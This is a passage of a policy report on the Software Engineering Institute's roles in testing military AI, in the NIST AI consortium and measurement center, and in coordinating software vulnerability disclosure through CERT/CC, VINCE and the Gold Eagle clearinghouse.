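### CaTE's guidebook and the Pentagon's

In April 2025 CaTE published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Such weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. CaTE recommended ways for programs to discuss trust, trustworthiness, calibrated trust and ethics, and to build them into design and testing. It treated calibrated trust as a process that takes place as people deal with a system, which suggests that programs should check trust repeatedly rather than certify it once. CaTE described the practices and metrics it drew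 on as emerging, which is consistent with the results of the Army's survey.

These weapons also make calibrated trust harder to measure. When nobody approves each target, a tester has no acceptance rate to record. The important decision to rely on the weapon comes earlier, when a commander chooses where to send it and for what job. A test of calibrated trust would therefore have to examine whether commanders hold the weapon back in conditions where it performs badly.

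Five months later the Pentagon issued its own manual, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control, whether or not they are weapons, and it is mostly about test methods. One is the assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. Another is runtime assurance, in which a simpler and better-understood mechanism watches the system and takes over if it leaves safe limits. A few of the manual's several dozen sections cover the relationship between people and the weapon, which was CaTE's focus.

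The two guidebooks have much in common, and both deal with trust and with testing throughout a system's life. But the Pentagon's guidebook does not list the SEI or CaTE in its references or acronyms. The omission is striking because the same research and engineering office had co-founded CaTE. The guidebook does cite the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Center for Naval Analyses, which are also federally funded centers.

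The overlap is not good evidence of SEI influence either. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses had argued for assurance cases in 2021 and pointed out that leading international standards bodies already preferred them. Both guidebooks also appear to draw on a CDAO framework for testing how people and AI work together. Although CaTE had been working on measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems for two years, the Pentagon's guidebook still described the department's measures as "not yet comprehensive or mature."

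### Can a defense-funded center judge defense AI?

A center that depends on Pentagon funding may be slow to tell the Pentagon that a weapon does not work. Smith's slides call the SEI "a partner with the DoD on the RAI journey to trust," and auditors do not usually describe their relationship with a client that way. The timing of CaTE's launch adds to the concern. The day before Sablon described the center to DefenseScoop, the deputy secretary of defense had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. That deadline gives officials an interest in finding the systems trustworthy.

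However, outsiders would struggle to do much of this work. Mezzacappa and colleagues spent a month embedded with soldiers and held some focus groups in a classified space. DIU's vendors hesitated to share details even with DIU, which was paying them. DIU also found that many vendors were the only people monitoring their own systems, so the alternative to the SEI is often less independent. Defense researchers can also publish unwelcome results, as DIU did about monitoring and the Army team did about its survey.

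Those criticisms concerned methods and staffing, however, and did not end any weapons program. The SEI's closeness to the user is a good reason to have it develop measures of trust, but a much weaker reason to let it or its sponsor be the only judge of a particular weapon. The Pentagon wrote its 2025 manual mainly for "independent government test teams," which are separate from the developers but still inside the department. Publishing the measures in enough detail for others to check them would help, even where the test data must stay secret.

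### Responsible AI under the Department of War

The Pentagon's September 2025 manual still reflected the older approach. It has a section on the ethical challenges of autonomous systems, and its references include the board's 2019 recommendations and a 2021 memo on implementing responsible AI. That November the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, released an acquisition strategy meant to remove bureaucratic hurdles and speed up the adoption of AI. The SEI adapted its case to the new priority, arguing in the notice for *AI for the Warfighter*, its podcast on the strategy, that getting AI to the military "requires disciplined AI Engineering."

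Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the meaning of responsible AI more directly in a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum. He told the department to use models without supplier restrictions on lawful military uses and to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This settles who may limit a system's use, but it makes the "reliable" principle harder to apply, because that principle calls for defining a system's uses explicitly and testing it within them. A supplier cannot test for every lawful use, so the military office that chooses a use would have to define it and collect the evidence itself. In 2022, DIU found that such offices often lacked the people and tools even to monitor the systems they already had.

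## Carnegie Mellon in the NIST consortium, the measurement center and the vulnerability clearinghouse

Anyone can comment on a NIST draft, but since 2024 NIST has also worked with outside organizations before a draft exists, through a consortium that Carnegie Mellon University joined in February 2024. The university also hosts an AI measurement center that NIST funds. The SEI's own part in the consortium and the center is hard to see. The SEI is much more visible in cybersecurity, where it built and runs a platform that the government uses to get software flaws fixed.

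### How the consortium works

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) in November 2023 and started its work the following January. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal agency. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, people cannot join as individuals, and a member organization must name in its agreement everyone who contributes, even informally. Carnegie Mellon's agreement would therefore show which SEI staff take part, if any do. NIST's public member list, updated on October 20, 2026, includes only the names of organizations.

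The list includes Carnegie Mellon, the SEI's parent organization, but not the SEI itself. It also includes MITRE, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which are parent organizations of other federally funded research centers. Carnegie Mellon's entry could therefore cover SEI staff. But it may not, because Purdue's entry names its Governance and Responsible AI Lab, while Carnegie Mellon's doesn't name any unit.

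When Carnegie Mellon University joined the consortium, its *CMU Advances Trustworthy AI as Part of AI Safety Institute Consortium* cited the SEI's AI security response team and CaTE, the Pentagon-backed center for measuring trust, as examples of the university's work on safe AI. But the four people it quoted were the vice president for research and the deans of Heinz College, computer science and engineering. The computer science dean, Martial Hebert, described a team "spanning engineering, computer science and public policy." The university counted the SEI's projects among its credentials, but this doesn't show that SEI staff sat in the working groups.

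### A new name and six task groups

On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and told members to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. The new aims include promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* connected the change to the Trump administration's wider move away from the word "safety," which had already led NIST to rename its AI Safety Institute. Existing members could stay if they signed an amended agreement. NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August, in six task groups:

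- **TEVV zero drafts:** early drafts of testing standards, which NIST will pass to private standards bodies.
- **Documentation cards:** templates for describing datasets, models, systems and the tests that people have run on them.
- **Evaluation and measurement methods:** a list of the gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation, in order of priority.
- **Annotation for risks and validity:** tools for a NIST program that assesses AI's risks and impacts.
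- **BENGAL:** work with IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence community, on problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive data, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.
- **Chemical and biological security:** a revived group that shares ways of evaluating AI in those fields.

The TEVV group is closest to the SEI's view of AI. NIST wants the group to provide tools for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use, which is nearly how the SEI's staff explain verification and validation. The documentation group also fits, because assurance depends on a record of what a system is for and how it did in tests. Neither match shows that the SEI helped choose the groups, since NIST and the Pentagon use the same vocabulary. The SEI's contributions will also be difficult to trace, because a private standards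 committee could change or remove any sentence that an SEI engineer put into a zero draft.

The amended agreement makes this harder. It gives members a short standard statement that they are collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, and NIST tells them to say nothing more in public. Members can repost NIST's announcements but must send op-eds to NIST for clearance. Carnegie Mellon's 2024 announcement, which included four quotations and a list of projects, went far beyond what these terms now allow. The terms help explain why so little is known about who contributes what, but they are too recent to explain the first two years. FedScoop pointed out that NIST itself had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments in that period.

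### The measurement center at Heinz College

In September 2024 NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million, less than a third of the budget for CaTE's pilot, to set up the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC). The center is at Heinz College, outside the SEI. Its research lead is Ramayya Krishnan, who had signed the 2021 comments to NIST with SEI staff. At the launch, Carnegie Mellon expected CaTE and the SEI's AI security team to coordinate with the center.

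AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into four phases. Suppose a county wants a chatbot to help residents apply for food aid (the example is invented). In the scoping phase, the team decides which questions the chatbot should answer and what data it needs. Next, the team tests the model on past questions with known answers to see whether it is worth further work. In the third phase, red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail. A benefits expert might describe an unusual household to draw out wrong advice, while a security expert tries to extract another applicant's details. The last phase is a field trial, perhaps in one county office, where the team checks whether residents get the aid they are entitled to.

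AIMSEC calls its approach "shifting left," meaning that testing happens earlier in a project. Developers produce evidence about the model while they build it, so testers don't have to start from nothing at the end. Matt Gaston of the SEI made much the same complaint about AI development in 2021, but software engineers have talked about shifting left for years, so AIMSEC may not have got the idea from him.

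The evidence of joint work on red-teaming is firmer. AIMSEC's *Publications* lists the SEI's July 2025 technical report, *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, among its faculty's papers. The report's seven authors include Hoda Heidari, affiliated with AIMSEC, and Nathan VanHoudnos, another contributor to the SEI's 2021 comments. The subject suits the partnership because security teams staged mock attacks on computer networks long before the practice was applied to chatbots.

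In 2026, the center mostly produced tools and held meetings. In September, AIMSEC introduced MARS, an open-source environment for testing AI systems, and in October it held a workshop with Microsoft Research on evaluating AI agents. Krishnan and a colleague also introduced a method that helps small models reach up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks. NIST could use any of this work in its guidance, but there is no report on AIMSEC's news page that it has. A NIST standard based on MARS would be evidence of Carnegie Mellon's influence, but not necessarily of the SEI's.

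### CERT/CC and its AI security team

The SEI has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988, when it set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the first computer security incident response team. When someone finds a flaw that attackers could use, CERT/CC can tell the affected companies, help them work together and publish a warning once they have had time to prepare a fix. In November 2023 the SEI added a team to analyze attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* directed people who find such problems to CERT/CC's existing report form.

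Flaws in AI are awkward to report because many products can share one model. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, explained in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that a person who finds a flaw usually tells a single vendor and does not check whether other vendors' products have it. In 2026 her team helped outside researchers build FLARE-AI, a website that turns a description of an AI flaw into a standard, machine-readable report. The user can have the report sent to the SEI, whose experts review it and contact all the affected companies if it warrants action.

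That service covers flaws in AI, but in 2026 the federal government was more worried that AI could now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people could sort and fix them.

### Was VINCE new?

President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for such flaws on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury Department leads it, with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The launch release mentions neither the SEI nor its platform for handling reports, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Officials described both to reporters, whose accounts differ on what was new. Morris's *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* refers to "a newly developed coordination platform," while The Stack's *Gold Eagle* says the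 whole arrangement looked much like the old system.

VINCE was six years old by then. CERT/CC told software vendors in *VINCE* (2020) that it had started using the platform in March 2020 to replace coordination by email. CISA was also using it before Gold Eagle. Two months before the launch, Kendall Bean, who leads a team at Idaho National Laboratory that handles vulnerability coordination cases for CISA, called it "CISA's dedicated vulnerability coordination platform" in *Insights into the CVD Process* (2026).

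The new part is the software that handles reports before they reach VINCE. Gold Eagle takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE, according to the summary of CISA's guidance in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). The SEI seems to have worked on this software too. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the SEI had supported the government in building the intake platform, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. How much of it the SEI built is unclear. The exact boundary between the two systems is also unclear, because an SEI spokesman later described VINCE itself as taking in reports at "AI scale."

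The arrangement may already be changing. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to launch VINCE-NT, a successor to VINCE, on September 17, 2026, and to require it for all reports to CISA after November 17. People could still use VINCE to reach CERT/CC. The notice does not identify who built or runs VINCE-NT, and on November 30 it still had the heading "Launching Soon." If CISA runs the new platform without the SEI, the institute will lose much of its role in Gold Eagle.

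### One report, from intake to disclosure

A report would move through the system, as CISA described it in August 2026, as in this example. Suppose a bank's engineers use an AI model to examine an open-source library that opens PDF files, and discover that a specially made file can take over the computer that opens it. Dozens of companies have built the library into their products.

1. **Intake.** The bank sends the details to Gold Eagle, which checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has reported it already.
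2. **Opening a case.** The report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, so it becomes a case in VINCE. CERT/CC does not take every flaw that people send it. It looks for cases where a third party would help, for instance because the vendor has stopped answering or, as here, because many vendors are affected.
3. **Bringing people together.** An analyst searches old cases and the public catalog of known flaws, then invites the library's maintainers and the affected companies. Everyone on the case can read the whole discussion, including posts from before they joined. Under the old email system, CERT/CC had to pass messages back and forth.
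4. **Fixing.** The maintainers write a patch and the companies test it in their products. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days before it publishes, which it admits can be a "pretty tough deadline" for a large organization.
5. **Disclosure.** The flaw gets a number in the public catalog, usually from the vendor. CERT/CC may assign one to a case it is coordinating, but typically only after the vendor has declined. CERT/CC then publishes a note on the flaw, and the companies' customers can install the fix.

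Software can do most of step 1, but steps 3 and 4 need people who can persuade competing companies and unpaid volunteers to keep a secret and work to the same date.

### Can CERT/CC handle the load?

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC was "not currently funded with enough analysts to handle a program of this size." Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. SEI spokesman Paul Ruggiero said that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze reports and put them in order before they reached CERT/CC.

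That answers only part of the objection. In an invented example, if 2,000 reports arrive each week, 1,200 are duplicates and half of the rest are wrong, the software cuts the pile to 400. If the analysts can open 100 cases a week, 3,000 reports are waiting after ten weeks. Better AI models would make the backlog grow faster, since fewer of their reports would be wrong and filtered out. CERT/CC can limit its caseload by sending simple flaws straight to the vendor, and Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, expected it to receive mainly the cases that need national coordination. But then Gold Eagle would be a much smaller program than the White House described.

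It is also unclear who would pay for more analysts. CISA sponsors CERT/CC's report form, the Pentagon sponsors the SEI, and Treasury leads Gold Eagle. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, noted that a center like the SEI can work for other agencies only under limited legal authorities, so the way Treasury assigns the work could affect how the program runs.

Treasury's leadership drew criticism for other reasons. Moussouris said that researchers and vendors had trusted CERT/CC for decades and had working relationships with CISA, while Treasury had neither the mission nor the relationships. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given the job of raising awareness of flaws to CISA, which the administration had since cut back and which he wanted the government to restaff. In an August 14 fact sheet cited by Cybersecurity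 Dive, CISA said that it was helping to run the clearinghouse and expected it to help reduce risk to essential software. Treasury's role makes some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws and Treasury is well placed to recruit them, but it is not obviously suited to coordinating software repairs.

Stamos also thought the private sector was doing well enough on its own. The Linux Foundation had set up a coordination program called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard had its own program, Athena. CISA said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that Gold Eagle would supplement such efforts, not replace them. Even Lorenc, whose company runs one of the alternatives, saw a role for the government in telling people which flaws matter and what to do about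 them. The government knows more than any company about what foreign hackers are after.

A central store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target for attackers. In the public code for *VINCE*, CERT/CC's platform, there are separate applications and databases for coordinators, vendors and the general public, so someone who stole one vendor's password would see only part of the system. But the coordinators' application has access to all three databases, so a break-in there would be far worse.

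Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. A 2015 law protects them from liability when they share information on cyber threats with the government, but Congress had extended it only to September 30, 2026. A White House official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged." The law firm K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that, even while the law is in force, sending a report through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the government.

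A well-run clearinghouse can still leave software unfixed. Krell, a critic quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, said that federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers were known to be using, and argued that coordination does not provide the engineers needed to install patches.

### A proposed network of testing sites

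In an October 2026 memo that AIMSEC published, Krishnan, Eric Heim and Vyas Sekar proposed a national network of accredited sites to improve what goes into the system. AI agents could test software safely at these sites, which security engineers call cyber ranges, under shared rules. The sites would help organizations that cannot afford their own testing, and would send verified findings to Gold Eagle and VINCE.

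A small water utility, for example, cannot let an AI agent attack the software that runs its pumps, and it probably has nobody who could set up a safe copy. A testing site could set up the copy and run the attack there, so someone would already have shown that a flaw was real before CERT/CC received the report. The network would do less to ease the shortage of analysts, because it would find flaws in software that few people examine now, and each flaw that involved several vendors would need a coordinator.

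The proposal would also bring more work to a platform that the authors' university runs, so the government should hear from the Linux Foundation and other coordinators before choosing where the findings go. It need not reject the proposal for this reason, since few organizations have handled as many of these cases as CERT/CC.
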